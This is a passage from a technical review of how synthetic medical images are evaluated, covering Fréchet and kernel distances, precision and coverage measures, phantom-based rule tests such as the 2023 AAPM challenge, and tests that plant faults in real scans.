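| ADA | 24% | 1.24 | 1.89 |
| APA | 10% | 1.37 | 2.22 |
| DiffAugment | 34% | 0.78 | 4.67 |

The specialists found DiffAugment's images the most convincing. The photograph-trained network ranked them first, while the radiology-trained network ranked them last, even though its training set, RadImageNet, contains about 300,000 CT scans. On chest X-rays, the photograph-trained networks ranked the four GANs in the same order as three radiologists did, but this comparison is less fair to the radiology-trained networks because RadImageNet contains no chest X-rays.

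The distances in the table are relative to a baseline, the distance between two random halves of the real data. Each half contains only half the real images, which tends to raise the baseline, while the comparison with synthetic images used the full real set and 50,000 generated images. DiffAugment's 0.78 therefore does not mean that its images were more realistic than real ones.

Woodland and colleagues also report a significant correlation of 0.475 between expert ratings and the distance computed with SwAV, a network that learned from photographs without labels, but the p-value of 0.064 is above their own threshold of 0.05. Their results overall still favour the photograph-trained encoders, as do the mammogram ratings that Konz and colleagues collected. Both groups suggest that RadImageNet encoders, which learned to recognise disease, may focus too much on small regions to judge a whole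 image.

These comparisons concern only how real the images look. RadFID predicted segmentation performance better in the translation experiments, so the choice of encoder may depend on what researchers want to measure. The training method probably matters too. Newer medical encoders, some of which learn from millions of scans without disease labels, may not share RadImageNet's weaknesses. Researchers working with tissue slides face a similar choice between general and pathology-trained encoders.

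The choice of features can change which generator ranks first. Seyfarth and colleagues compared 24 chest X-ray generators using the same formula with two encoders, one trained on RadImageNet and one on photographs. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.45, and a different generator came first in each. Rankings based on radiomic features can also differ from those based on encoders. In their CT experiments, one generator's Fréchet distance was 14 times lower than another's with a medical encoder, but the other had the better FRD.

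Raw values from different encoders are not comparable either. Konz and colleagues' RadFID values for translated images were all below 1, while the FID values for the same images ranged from about 19 to 250. Such values can be interpreted against a real-to-real baseline computed with the same encoder. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* reports this baseline for FID, the SwAV distance and FRD by comparing halves of the real training set, and also shows how much each score changes when one half has added noise or blur. *SynthVal* (Guidotti, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool that makes it easier to try several options by combining different transformer encoders with the Fréchet and two other distances.

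### Kernel distances

A kernel is a formula $k(a,b)$ that measures how similar two images' features are. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between them:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are two real images and $y$ and $y'$ two synthetic ones. If both sets have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

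The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) uses FID's encoder and the kernel $(a \cdot b/m + 1)^3$, where $m$ is the number of features. Its usual estimate is correct on average for any number of images, which makes it better suited than FID to small datasets. CMMD takes its features from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, and uses a Gaussian kernel, which declines smoothly as the features of two images get farther apart.

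The kernel determines which differences the distance can detect. With a single feature, KID's kernel compares only the averages of $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$. These averages are 0, 1 and 0 for both a standard normal feature and one that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so KID would miss the absence of medium-sized tumours, just as the Fréchet distance does. A Gaussian kernel with a width of 1 would detect it, giving an MMD² of about 0.04.

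When Konz and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel with FRD's radiomic features, the correlations with task performance were near zero or in the wrong direction for all but one task. On three of the four datasets, the kernel version ranked the translation models in nearly the opposite order to the Fréchet version. Konz and colleagues suspect that the kernel needed tuning. With 464 standardised features, the average squared distance between two unrelated real images is 928. If the kernel's width is 1, their similarity is around $e^{-464}$, effectively zero, so only near duplicates have much effect on the result.

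### Separating realism from variety

A single distance cannot show whether a generator produces unrealistic images or leaves some kinds out. Four other measures are designed to separate these faults using nearest neighbours. The evaluator draws a ball around each real image in feature space that just reaches its $k$-th nearest real neighbour, and does the same around each synthetic image using its synthetic neighbours.

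As an example, take one feature and $k=1$. Four real images have the values 0, 1, 2 and 10, and three synthetic images have the values 1.5, 1.6 and 5.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of synthetic images inside at least one real ball | 3/3 |
| Recall | Share of real images inside at least one synthetic ball | 1/4 |
| Density | Average number of real balls containing a synthetic image, divided by $k$ | 5/3 |
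| Coverage | Share of real balls containing at least one synthetic image | 3/4 |

Precision and density measure realism, while recall and coverage measure variety. The example also shows how a single outlier can distort the results. The real image at 10 is far from the others, so its ball stretches from 2 to 18. The synthetic image at 5 falls inside that ball, so it counts as realistic even though no real image is closer than 3 units, and the outlier counts as covered. Recall is above zero only because the synthetic image at 5 also has a large ball. Density is less sensitive than precision to a few oversized balls, but it is hard to interpret because it can exceed 1.

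Two critiques from 2025 examine these weaknesses. Ossi Räisä, Boris van Breugel and Mihaela van der Schaar ran simple tests with known answers and concluded that all current measures of realism and variety are flawed, partly because of outliers and unclear upper and lower limits. Nicolas Salvy and colleagues proposed versions of density and coverage that limit the size of the balls and the influence of each image. They also calibrated the scores so that they fall in proportion to the share of bad images.

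Despite these problems, precision and recall can reveal a trade-off that FID does not. When Seyfarth and colleagues replaced a small diffusion network for lung CT with a wider one, the Fréchet distance improved from 0.37 to 0.03 and precision rose from 0.53 to 0.99. But recall fell from 0.88 to 0.51, so only 25 of the 49 real scans in the reference set were inside a synthetic ball, down from 43.

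None of these measures penalises copying. In the same study, the CT generator with the lowest Fréchet distance of 27 produced 625 likely copies of training scans among its 800 images. Using reference scans from patients outside the training set did not prevent this generator from ranking first.

### Using the distance for training

Since April 2026, developers have had a practical way to train generators directly on a Fréchet distance. Earlier attempts estimated the distance from one small batch of images at a time, so the estimates were too noisy. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) solved this by estimating the distance from many more generated images than it used to adjust the generator. *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models* (2026) describes how the method spread to other kinds of generator and applies it to the network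 that expands compressed images to full size.

*Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (Marshall, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) applied the method to diffusion models that generate liver CT and brain MRI images from masks. The researchers stored the features of 5,000 generated images. At each training step, the model generated 48 new images, and their features replaced the oldest 48 in the store. Training then adjusted the model to reduce the distance between the stored features and those of real images. The researchers also trained segmentation programs with the synthetic images and tested them on real scans from other patients.

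The table gives FRD and the Dice score for tumours, in percent. For the brain, the score covers the part of the tumour that brightens after an injection of contrast agent.

| Dataset | FRD before and after | Dice before and after | Dice after training on the photograph-trained Inception distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiTS (liver CT) | 63.6 → 24.1 | 46.9 → 52.3 | 44.5 |
| MCT-LTDiag (liver CT) | 69.2 → 4.4 | 60.9 → 64.5 | 55.8 |
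| BraTS (brain MRI) | 58.5 → 6.0 | 65.0 → 66.9 | 65.3 |

The method helped when it used a suitable medical encoder, but usefulness improved much less than the fall in FRD suggests. On brain MRI, ordinary augmentation such as rotating and flipping real images did even better, with a Dice score of 68.2. The gains may also be somewhat overstated, because the researchers seem to have chosen each dataset's encoder using the same segmentation results.

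The last column gives a reason for caution about FID, because training the model to reduce the distance that FID measures made its images less useful on both liver datasets. A radiology-trained Inception network also gave a worse result on MCT-LTDiag, at 52.4.

Experiments on photographs show that a generator's score can improve without its images getting better. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, kept a generator fixed and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower its FID when added to every image. The pattern was clearly visible, yet it cut FID from 3.31 to 2.56. In another experiment, they trained a generator on the Inception distance. Late in training, that distance fell by 29.4% while the distance measured with CLIP rose by 8.5%. They call this "Fréchet hacking".

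A generator can achieve a low distance without producing realistic images because many different sets of images share the same means and covariances. If the generator was not trained on the distance, a low value is some evidence of realism, since the generator would be unlikely to match the real statistics by accident. If it was, a low value mainly shows that the training worked. Gao and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a second encoder that keeps learning to detect the remaining differences, but a score from that encoder would not be independent evidence either.

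A different encoder gives a better test, but not a fully independent one, because encoders often respond to the same image properties. Marshall and colleagues did not train on FRD, for example, yet FRD fell much more than segmentation improved. Choosing the best of many generators by FID and then reporting that FID is a milder form of the same problem.

FRD is partly protected because PyRadiomics does not provide the gradients that this kind of training needs. That protection would disappear if someone wrote a differentiable version of the features, and developers can still use FRD to choose between models. Konz and colleagues recommend using FRD for evaluation and another loss for training. Developers should also state which distances they used for training and selection, so that evaluators can give more weight to tests used for neither.

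## Testing generators on images whose correct statistics are known

With real scans, an evaluator has only a sample of patients and can only estimate the correct statistics. To avoid this problem, the evaluator can train a generator on artificial images that a program draws by explicit rules. If every training image contains exactly eight Xs, the evaluator can count the Xs in each generated image, and any count other than eight is an error. The program can also draw as many reference images as the evaluator needs.

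Researchers call such a program a stochastic image model if it imitates a type of scan, and a stochastic context model if it draws abstract patterns with rules that resemble anatomical ones. "Stochastic" means the images vary at random within the rules. Most of the experiments below date from 2021 to 2024, so their error rates are for older generators.

### Simulated breast texture, ultrasound and breast slices

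Kelkar and colleagues used three kinds of stochastic image model. One scatters clusters of blobs to imitate the texture of a mammogram. Another imitates ultrasound speckle, the grainy pattern produced by overlapping echoes from many tiny structures. The third takes slices from random digital breasts, known as phantoms, built with the US Food and Drug Administration's VICTRE software. The researchers trained a separate StyleGAN2, a popular GAN from 2020, on at least 100,000 images from each version of these models.

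The GANs' images looked realistic, and their basic statistics were correct. Each generated set matched the simulated one in its grey-level histogram and its autocorrelation, which measures how similar pixels are on average at each distance. But several statistics that the researchers computed for each image separately did not match.

One test statistic for the breast slices was the ratio of fat to glandular tissue, which affects both the risk of cancer and how well a mammogram can show it. VICTRE builds four types of breast, so a histogram of this ratio has four peaks. The GAN missed or distorted several of them. During training, FID settled while the error in the ratio kept fluctuating, so a developer who used FID to decide when to stop could have chosen a poor version of the model.

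The GAN also failed to reproduce a rare group in one set of speckle images, where 95% of the images had one density of scatterers (the structures that produce the echoes) and 5% had a higher density. Yet the researchers' summary score for the statistic that separates the two groups was better for this set than for any other speckle set, possibly because such a small group has little effect on the score. When the two groups were the same size, the GAN generated too many images that fell between them.

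The speckle images also show how a correct average can lead to a wrong measurement. If $s$ is the squared ratio of an image's mean intensity to its standard deviation, the number of scatterers in each small patch of tissue is approximately

$$\hat N = \frac{s}{1-s}.$$

In the set with the densest speckle, Kelkar and colleagues found an average $s$ of 0.89 for both simulated and generated images, but the generated values were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.047 instead of 0.032. The average estimate $\hat N$ was 9.8 for the generated images and 7.5 for the simulated ones. In this range $\hat N$ rises very steeply with $s$, from 8.1 at $s = 0.89$ to 10.1 at $s = 0.91$, which also makes the estimate unreliable for real speckle this dense. For the three sparser sets, the estimates for generated and simulated images agreed to within about 3%.

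The researchers used StyleGAN2's default settings, and tuning might have improved its results. They also lacked the resources to compute confidence intervals, so they do not firmly claim that FID ranks the models differently from the other measures.

### Flags, cells and letters

In a 2021 study, Deshpande and colleagues tested StyleGAN2 and an older GAN, ProGAN, on three kinds of abstract image. All the trained models had FID scores between 2 and 10, which would normally count as good.

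Each flag picture consists of 256 squares, of which 80 are lighter and form one of eight patterns. The Voronoi pictures imitate cells under a microscope. A program scatters points at random, divides the picture into regions by assigning each pixel to the nearest point, and shades larger regions more brightly. Each alphabet picture contains 64 letters, and each letter appears the same number of times in every picture.

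| Rule | Images breaking it, ProGAN | Images breaking it, StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag: lighter squares form one of the eight patterns | about 2% | about 2% |
| Flag: correct spread of grey values in the lighter squares | 100% | 100% |
| Flag: correct spread of grey values in the darker squares | 1% | 91% |
| Voronoi: larger regions are brighter (rank correlation of at least 0.8) | 3% | 2% |
| Alphabet: exact number of each letter | 99.8% | 99.9% |

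The lighter squares in the flags, mentioned earlier, have grey values that are right over the whole set but wrong in each image. This can happen if some images have too many bright pixels and others too few.

The test was strict, though, because the lighter squares of one flag contain 20,480 pixels, enough to detect an average error of one or two grey levels out of 256. We therefore can't infer from a failure rate of 100% how large the errors were. An error of two grey levels would matter for a measurement in Hounsfield units, but probably not for a program that only has to find the squares.

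The alphabet results are harder to dismiss, because a missing letter is a visible mistake. ProGAN malformed one letter in 6,250 and StyleGAN2 one in 73. In about 99% of the images, the letter counts were compatible with the correct proportions under a standard statistical test. But only 18 of 10,000 ProGAN images and 6 of 10,000 StyleGAN2 images had exactly the right counts. If a generator picked each letter independently with the right probabilities, about one image in 44,000 would be exactly right, so the GANs had learned something about the counts, though very little.

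The letters also had to appear in certain pairs. Every Y in the training images stood directly to the right of an X, but 37% of ProGAN's Ys did not, and StyleGAN2 did worse. A comparable error in a chest X-ray would be a rib not attached to a vertebra.

The Voronoi training images had 16, 32, 48 or 64 regions, but both GANs also generated images with numbers of regions in between. When trained on shaded images, each GAN violated two known mathematical properties of Voronoi diagrams in fewer than 6% of its images. Both did worse when the researchers removed the shading and trained them on the outlines alone, even though outlines look simpler to a person. Every StyleGAN2 image then violated the two properties, as did 10% to 12% of ProGAN's.

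### Diffusion models followed more of the rules

The same group later repeated the tests with diffusion models. Deshpande and colleagues compared a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, a latent diffusion model, StyleGAN2 and the newer StyleGAN-XL, giving each the same computing time for a given image size.

| Test | Pixel diffusion | Latent diffusion | StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: images with exact letter counts | 98% | not tested | 0.08% |
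| Voronoi: rank correlation of size and brightness below 0.9 | 4% | 0.1% | 13.7% |
| Breast slices: error in shape features | 0.049 | 0.160 | 0.278 |
| Breast slices: error in ligament features | 0.006 | 0.109 | 0.195 |

The errors in the last two rows range from 0 to 1, where 0 means generated images resemble training images as closely as training images resemble one another. StyleGAN-XL did worst on the Voronoi images, where 98% of its images had a correlation below 0.9. The researchers suspect that its reliance on features from everyday photographs hurt its performance.

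The jump from 0.08% to 98% on the alphabet shows that it would be misleading to apply the GAN results to generators in general. But the pixel diffusion model still made mistakes. In about one in a thousand flag images, it put lighter squares in positions that were dark in every training image, which StyleGAN2 never did. Deshpande and colleagues also report that none of the diffusion model's flags had acceptable grey values in either the lighter or the darker squares.

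A more worrying fault was that its breast slices had broken ligaments more often than the training images. People without medical training saw major breaks in a third of 200 generated images and a sixth of 200 training images, a difference very unlikely to be chance, even though the error in the ligament features was a near-perfect 0.006. The model also generated some breasts made almost entirely of glandular tissue, unlike any in the training set, and StyleGAN2 reproduced the ratio of fat to glandular tissue better.

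Two common remedies did not fully correct the errors. Giving the diffusion model a class label stopped it from producing Voronoi images that fell between classes and from lightening forbidden squares in the flags, but the distribution within each class was still slightly off. Starting from a model pre-trained on photographs did not help. With the same computing time, 9% of the pre-trained model's Voronoi images had a correlation below 0.9, compared with 4% for the model trained from scratch.

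Generating images that fall between the training classes isn't always a fault. Most of the diffusion model's in-between Voronoi images had the geometry of real Voronoi diagrams, while StyleGAN2's often did not. A generator that produces plausible new cases could help enlarge a training set, but it would distort a set meant to represent a particular population.

### The 2023 AAPM challenge

In 2023 the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) ran a competition based on this kind of test. *Report on the AAPM Grand Challenge on deep generative modeling* (Deshpande, Kelkar and colleagues, 2024) describes its design and results.

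The organisers took about 108,000 slices from VICTRE phantoms and simplified them to four tissues: fat, glandular tissue, skin and ligaments. They gave each tissue its own distribution of grey values, which made the tissues easy to separate afterwards. Fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense breasts appeared in the ratio 1:4:4:1, roughly as in the population, but the organisers did not tell the participants this.

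Twelve entrants made 58 submissions, and the organisers evaluated 10,000 images from each entrant's final model. They first excluded entries with an FID above 30 and entries that copied training images. They looked for copies by comparing the boundaries between fat and glandular tissue. Two entries failed only the FID check and one failed both checks, which left nine.

To rank the nine, the organisers computed more than 3,400 features per image, describing texture, shape, brightness and the ligament network. They kept most of these features secret so that nobody could train a model to match them. They then compressed each image's features into ten summary numbers using principal component analysis, which combines features that vary together. For two images with summary lists $a$ and $b$, the cosine distance is

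$$1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

The organisers computed this distance for 10,000 random pairs of training images and for 10,000 pairs of one training image and one generated image. They scored each entry by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic between the two sets of distances, averaged over 1,000 resamplings, and the entry with the lowest score won.

This score can miss errors of magnitude, because cosine distance depends only on the direction of the two lists, not their length. The distance between (1, 2) and (10, 20) is zero, so an image that differs from the average in the usual way but ten times too strongly would not stand out.

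The final ranking agreed poorly with the ranking by FID. It also hid large differences between types of feature, as the middle columns of this table show:

| Final rank | Texture rank | Fat-to-glandular ratio rank | Shape rank | Ligament rank | Share of fatty breasts (10% expected) | Coverage of fatty breasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 10% | 0.0 |
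| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 10% | 0.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 3% | 0.0 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 9% | 0.0 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 12% | 0.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 11% | 0.0 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 11% | 0.0 |
| 9 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 14% | 0.0 |

The winner, a latent diffusion model, came eighth of nine on texture. A developer who needed realistic texture would have done better with either of the joint runners-up, which combined a GAN with a second network that sharpened the GAN's images. One of these runners-up came eighth on the fat-to-glandular ratio. This ratio defines the type of breast, but the organisers gave every feature equal weight, so it counted no more than any of the thousands of others.

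The last two columns of the table show that a generator can get the proportions of breast types right and still miss the variety within a type. Seven of the eight entries with zero coverage had about the right share of fatty breasts, at least according to a classifier that had to assign every image to one of the four types, but their images of fatty breasts reproduced almost none of the variety in the real ones.

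Deshpande and colleagues warn that some of these zeros may be misleading. Their software identified tissues by grey value, so an entry with the wrong grey values could get the wrong ratio of fat to glandular tissue even if its anatomy was correct. This is less likely to explain the runner-up's zero in the second row, because its density, a measure of realism, was the expected 1.0 for fatty breasts. Its fatty breasts therefore probably resembled real ones but were too similar to one another.

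The winner was the only entry with good coverage in all four classes. Its developers gave the model the breast area and the fat-to-glandular ratio as inputs, so it did not have to learn how these vary between patients. Both runners-up also sorted the training images into groups first, then specified which group their models should generate.

All nine entries had faulty ligaments. In the winning entry and one other, the ligaments broke off sharply, and in the remaining seven they faded into the background. In two entries, nearly half the images were mirrored, probably because the developers had rotated training images for variety. One of these entries still came fourth, which fits the mathematical result that most texture features do not change when an image is mirrored.

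In one check, which is simple enough for any developer to copy, the organisers averaged 10,000 images from each set. Fat and glandular tissue can appear almost anywhere in the phantoms, so the average of the training images was nearly uniform inside the breast. In seven of the nine entries, the average had visible structure, so the generator must have kept putting the same tissue in the same place. For organs with a fixed position, such as the heart, the evaluator would have to compare the average with that of real scans.

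### What researchers have repeated since

There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026. No one seems to have published a direct repeat of these tests on the medical generators of 2026, so it is unknown how often images from current models break such rules.

In the closest follow-up, *Evaluation of Machine-generated Biomedical Images via A Tally-based Similarity Measure*, Brooks and Deshpande (2025) reused three sets of images from the AAPM challenge that clearly differed in quality and ranked them by eye. They then scored pairs of images by the weighted share of features on which the two agreed to within 20%. This tally separated all three sets, while an ordinary distance between the features made the two worse sets look about equally bad. However, the tally had an advantage because they had chosen and weighted its features using a classifier trained to reproduce their own ranking.

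They also built new artificial microscope images and altered them by known amounts, to test a distance based on a network trained on photographs. Raising the median brightness of the red channel by 2% gave a distance of 103 from a fresh set of unaltered images, and raising it by 32% gave only 134. Removing 32% of the bright spots in the green channel gave a distance of 367. The distance was therefore sensitive to some faults but changed little with others, and an evaluator could not have known which without a test of this kind.

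Outside medicine, Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, trained diffusion models on small pictures that followed geometric rules. One kind of picture showed the sun, a pole and the pole's shadow. The loose rule required the sun and the shadow to be on opposite sides of the pole, and the exact rule required the shadow's length to fit the sun's height.

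Han and colleagues generated 2,000 images for each of four such tasks. Between 25% and 42% lacked a required element, such as the pole. Among the rest, only one image broke a loose rule, but the exact relationships held only approximately. Larger training sets, higher resolution and newer network designs did not change this pattern. They also proved that, for a simplified model with a two-layer network, the usual way of training diffusion models leaves a fixed minimum error in such a rule.

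If medical generators behave the same way, they should come to make gross errors, such as leaving out an organ, only rarely before they get exact relationships right, such as that between heart size and chest width. Measurements would then matter more as generators improve, because the remaining errors would be hard to see.

### Are phantoms too simple?

Patients are far more complicated than flags or letters, so a generator might behave quite differently on real scans. It could draw the wrong number of ribs, for example, even if it always draws the right number of letters. Deshpande and colleagues partly accept this objection and describe their tests as "necessary but not sufficient".

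A generator could also fail an artificial test and still do well on real scans, because some of the rules are unlike anything in the body. The flags have sharp-edged squares filled with random grey values, and Deshpande and colleagues found that several modern GANs were especially difficult to train on them. Exact counts are also stricter than much of anatomy requires. Real tissue does not contain a fixed number of cells, so a slightly wrong count would do no harm.

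Still, failing a simple rule is informative, because the artificial tests are easier than real ones in that they provide more training data, and cleaner data. The GANs for the alphabet had 131,072 perfectly consistent training images, while Wang and colleagues' GAN for lung nodules had 340 real nodules. If a generator can't learn an exact rule from that much clean data, a developer has little reason to assume it will learn a similar one from a few hundred scans.

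The breast phantoms are also much more realistic than the abstract pictures. VICTRE's developers used them in a simulated trial of breast imaging that reproduced the result of a trial with real patients. Broken ligaments appeared in images from Kelkar and colleagues' GAN, the later diffusion model and all nine ranked challenge entries. Because the fault recurs across so many teams and designs, it is probably a general weakness with thin, connected structures. Blood vessels would be a sensible place to look for it in real scans, but the phantom results don't show how often it would occur there.

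One way researchers are making the artificial images more realistic is by adding detail by hand. *T-SYNTH* (2025) uses VICTRE to simulate images of breasts at four density levels, with lesions 5, 7 or 9 mm across. An evaluator could train a generator on such images and check whether the lesions it generates have the right sizes at each density level.

The other way is to learn the phantoms from patient data. *Establishing Stochastic Object Models from Noisy Data via Ambient Measurement-Integrated Diffusion* (2025) trains a diffusion model to produce clean phantoms from noisy medical measurements. These may look more like real anatomy, but nobody has written down the rules they follow. An evaluator would have to show that these phantoms are faithful before using them as the reference.

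## Planting faults in real scans to see whether a score notices

Artificial images follow known rules, but their anatomy is simplified. An evaluator can instead deliberately damage real scans, which keeps the real anatomy while making the faults known. If a score barely changes when the evaluator removes half the tumours, a good value of that score is no evidence that a generator draws tumours correctly.

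### Running the test

The evaluator divides real patients into a reference group and a source group, and compares the clean source scans with the reference scans. The evaluator then adds one fault to the source scans at several strengths and repeats the comparison each time. For a distance $d$, the response is

$$\Delta = d(\text{damaged}, \text{reference}) - d(\text{clean}, \text{reference}).$$

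The damaged and clean scans come from the same patients, so the subtraction removes most of the effect of patient selection. For a useful score, $\Delta$ rises steadily with the strength of the fault and exceeds the real-to-real variation before the fault becomes clinically important.

Seyfarth and colleagues ran the fullest recent audit of this kind, testing 233 combinations of fault and strength in lung CT and chest X-rays. For most comparisons, they used 200 CT scans or 1,024 X-rays on each side and repeated the test 20 times with different patient selections. They counted a fault as detected only if $\Delta$ was reliably above zero and its median exceeded the normal variation between clean sets.

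Suppose clean sets score between 2.0 and 2.6 against the reference, with a median of 2.3. A fault that adds 0.1 in every repeat has a real effect, but an evaluator who saw only the damaged set could not tell that effect from the effect of an unlucky choice of patients. Scores vary less between larger sets, so a fault missed with 200 scans might be detectable with 2,000.

No score detected every fault. Direct measurements of pixel intensity detected brightness shifts most consistently, so first-order checks are worth running even when a more elaborate score is available. Scores often missed the removal of whole kinds of image. Changing the encoder changed whether a score detected a fault, or how strong the fault had to be before it did, in 38% of the CT comparisons and 61% of the X-ray comparisons.

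Combining scores gave better predictions of how strong a planted fault was. For a brightness fault on CT, FID alone had an $R^2$ of only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. Adding a measure of the average HU in the left lung raised this to 0.90. The researchers chose this example after seeing the results, so it is probably close to the best case.

*HistoFID* (2026) describes a test with 25 planted faults in microscope images, in which the researchers rescaled each encoder's responses so that the weakest was 0 and the strongest 1. The rescaled responses show which faults affect an encoder most, but a response of 0 could still be well above the real-to-real baseline.

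Seyfarth and colleagues planted one fault at a time, but a generator may produce several faults whose effects on a score cancel out. Blur lowers the standard deviation in a patch of tissue and noise raises it, so an image with both faults can have the same standard deviation as a real scan.

### Why a missing lesion barely changes the score

Take a slice of 512 by 512 pixels and remove a lesion of 100 pixels that is 50 units brighter than its surroundings. The mean of the slice falls by

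$$\frac{100 \times 50}{512 \times 512} \approx 0.02 \text{ units}.$$

If the means of real slices vary between patients with a standard deviation of 20 units, an evaluator would need about 17 million independent slices in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting this shift. The effect on texture features is similarly diluted. If the lesion is 10 by 10 pixels, its left and right edges affect 20 horizontal pairs, and removing it lowers the co-occurrence contrast of the raw pixel values by about 0.2, whereas independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 units contributes 200.

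The same fault lowers the mean inside the lesion's outline by the full 50 units. If lesion means also vary by 20 units between patients, a handful of patients in each set would be enough to detect the fault.

Evaluators can restrict encoder-based distances in a similar way. In *Diffusion-Based Tumor Inpainting for Renal Segmentation under Clinical Data Scarcity* (2026), a model redrew only the tumour in real kidney scans. The researchers computed FID on 128 × 128-pixel crops centred on the tumour, because the unmodified anatomy would have dominated a whole-scan score. A 100-pixel lesion fills 0.6% of such a crop, compared with 0.04% of a full slice. FID is usually much higher for crops than for whole images, so the baseline must also come from crops.

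Nishankar and colleagues tested whether a score responds to lesions. Using expert outlines of brain tumours, they planted the same changes in the tumour and in a healthy region of equal area. Their score, which uses an encoder trained on radiology images, responded 1.4 to 1.8 times as strongly to changes in the tumour as to changes in the healthy region. With the encoder that FID uses, the ratio was about 1.05. The comparison is fair because the areas were equal, but the ratio does not show whether either response would exceed the variation between sets of real scans.

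Measuring only the lesion requires an accurate mask. If the mask covers 400 pixels and the lesion fills 100 of them, removing the lesion lowers the mean by 12.5 units instead of 50. Masks drawn by a segmentation program can cause a more serious problem. If the generator left out the lesion, the program may find nothing to outline, and the image then drops out of the comparison because of the fault the evaluator is looking for. Seyfarth and colleagues excluded failed organ masks when they compared organ volumes, so those comparisons may have left out some of the worst anatomy. The evaluator should report how often segmentation fails in real and synthetic scans.

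The structural similarity index (SSIM) inside a mask can also change when only pixels outside it change, according to *QICOM* (2026), which describes free software for measuring image quality. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two matched images within small windows, and a window near the edge of a mask extends beyond it. Using only windows completely inside the mask solved the problem, though a small lesion may have few of them. In the same tests, SSIM stayed close to its perfect value of 1 when the researchers made an image uniformly brighter, so it is a poor check on Hounsfield units.

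### Blurred tumours, copied scans and a missing artery

Deo and colleagues planted faults in real brain scans and computed more than a dozen scores, including FID, KID, precision, recall, density and coverage. They also ran a segmentation program on the damaged scans and estimated the quality of its outlines as a Dice score.

| Planted fault | Effect on the image scores | Estimated Dice, clean | Estimated Dice, strongest fault |
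|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred tumour edges | Almost none | 0.948 | 0.845 |
| Altered brightness pattern inside tumours | Almost none | 0.948 | 0.881 |
| Noise of the kind found in MRI | Most worsened | 0.907 | 0.451 |
| 45% of scans replaced by copies of training scans | Distances improved | 0.907 | 0.909 |
| 45% of scans replaced by repeats from the same set | Little | 0.907 | 0.912 |
| Rarest vessel anatomy removed | Distances could improve | 0.907 | 0.904 |
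| Altered contrast between grey and white matter | Distances detected a change | 0.907 | 0.908 |

The tumour results are what we would expect from the dilution example. Only one score, which measures how well the images fit into clusters of real ones, changed when the tumour edges were blurred, and it changed very little. Surgeons and radiotherapists depend on those edges to decide what to remove or irradiate.

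The results for copying are more worrying because the distances improved when copies replaced real scans. The images could not have become more realistic, since the scans being replaced were already real. An authenticity score, intended to detect near copies, fell sharply at the same time. Deo and colleagues suggest treating a better distance with worse authenticity as a warning sign of copying.

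They tested missing anatomy using the posterior communicating artery, a small artery at the base of the brain. In their scans, about 40% of people had it on both sides, 40% on one side and 20% on neither. Removing the people who had it on neither side made some distances look better. The artery occupies very few pixels, so chance differences between the remaining patients may have affected the distances more than the missing anatomy did.

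The segmentation score detected the tumour faults but not copying, missing anatomy or altered contrast. Even a perfect segmentation score would almost inevitably miss copying, because it averages over single images and a copied scan is about as easy to segment as the real scan it replaced.

The exact Dice values may also be unreliable, because a neural network predicted them. The researchers trained it on real scans with deliberately damaged outlines, for which they could calculate the true score. Blurring a tumour might cause errors in the network's predictions as well as in the segmentation, so the fall from 0.948 to 0.845 could come from either. The researchers could have computed the true Dice score, because they already had expert outlines of these tumours and used them to decide where to blur.

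The noise results also suggest that the predictions are rough. With Gaussian noise, the estimated Dice fell only from 0.804 at the lowest level to 0.799 at ten times that level. With the lowest level of Rician noise, the kind found in MRI, it was 0.904, even though the two kinds of noise are nearly identical where the signal is strong.

The study covers two collections of brain scans and one task. It did not test FRD, but Konz and colleagues have run their own corruption tests on that score. The insensitivity to tumour edges is probably the study's most general finding, because any score computed from a whole image dilutes small faults, but the size of the effect will vary with the features the score uses.

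Deo and colleagues suggest monitoring recall to find missing kinds of image, but recall can rise when kinds go missing. When Nishankar and colleagues progressively removed kinds of image from a set, recall rose at every layer of their encoder. For example, suppose synthetic tumours have sizes 0, 1 and 2, real ones have sizes 0, 1, 2 and 3.5, and a ball around each synthetic tumour reaches its nearest synthetic neighbour. The balls have a radius of 1 and contain three of the four real tumours, so recall is 75%. If the generator stops producing tumours of size 1, the radius grows to 2 and the balls contain all four real tumours, so recall rises to 100%.

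Coverage cannot rise in this way, because its balls depend only on the real images, and removing synthetic images can only leave more balls empty. This makes it the safer choice, though Seyfarth and colleagues found that coverage, like recall, generally responded late when they replaced varied images with duplicates.

### Searching for copied patients

Seyfarth and colleagues also planted copies of patients' scans. None of the general scores reliably detected them, and only a program designed to find copies did. Such a program finds the training scan most similar to each synthetic image and checks whether the match is closer than expected by chance.

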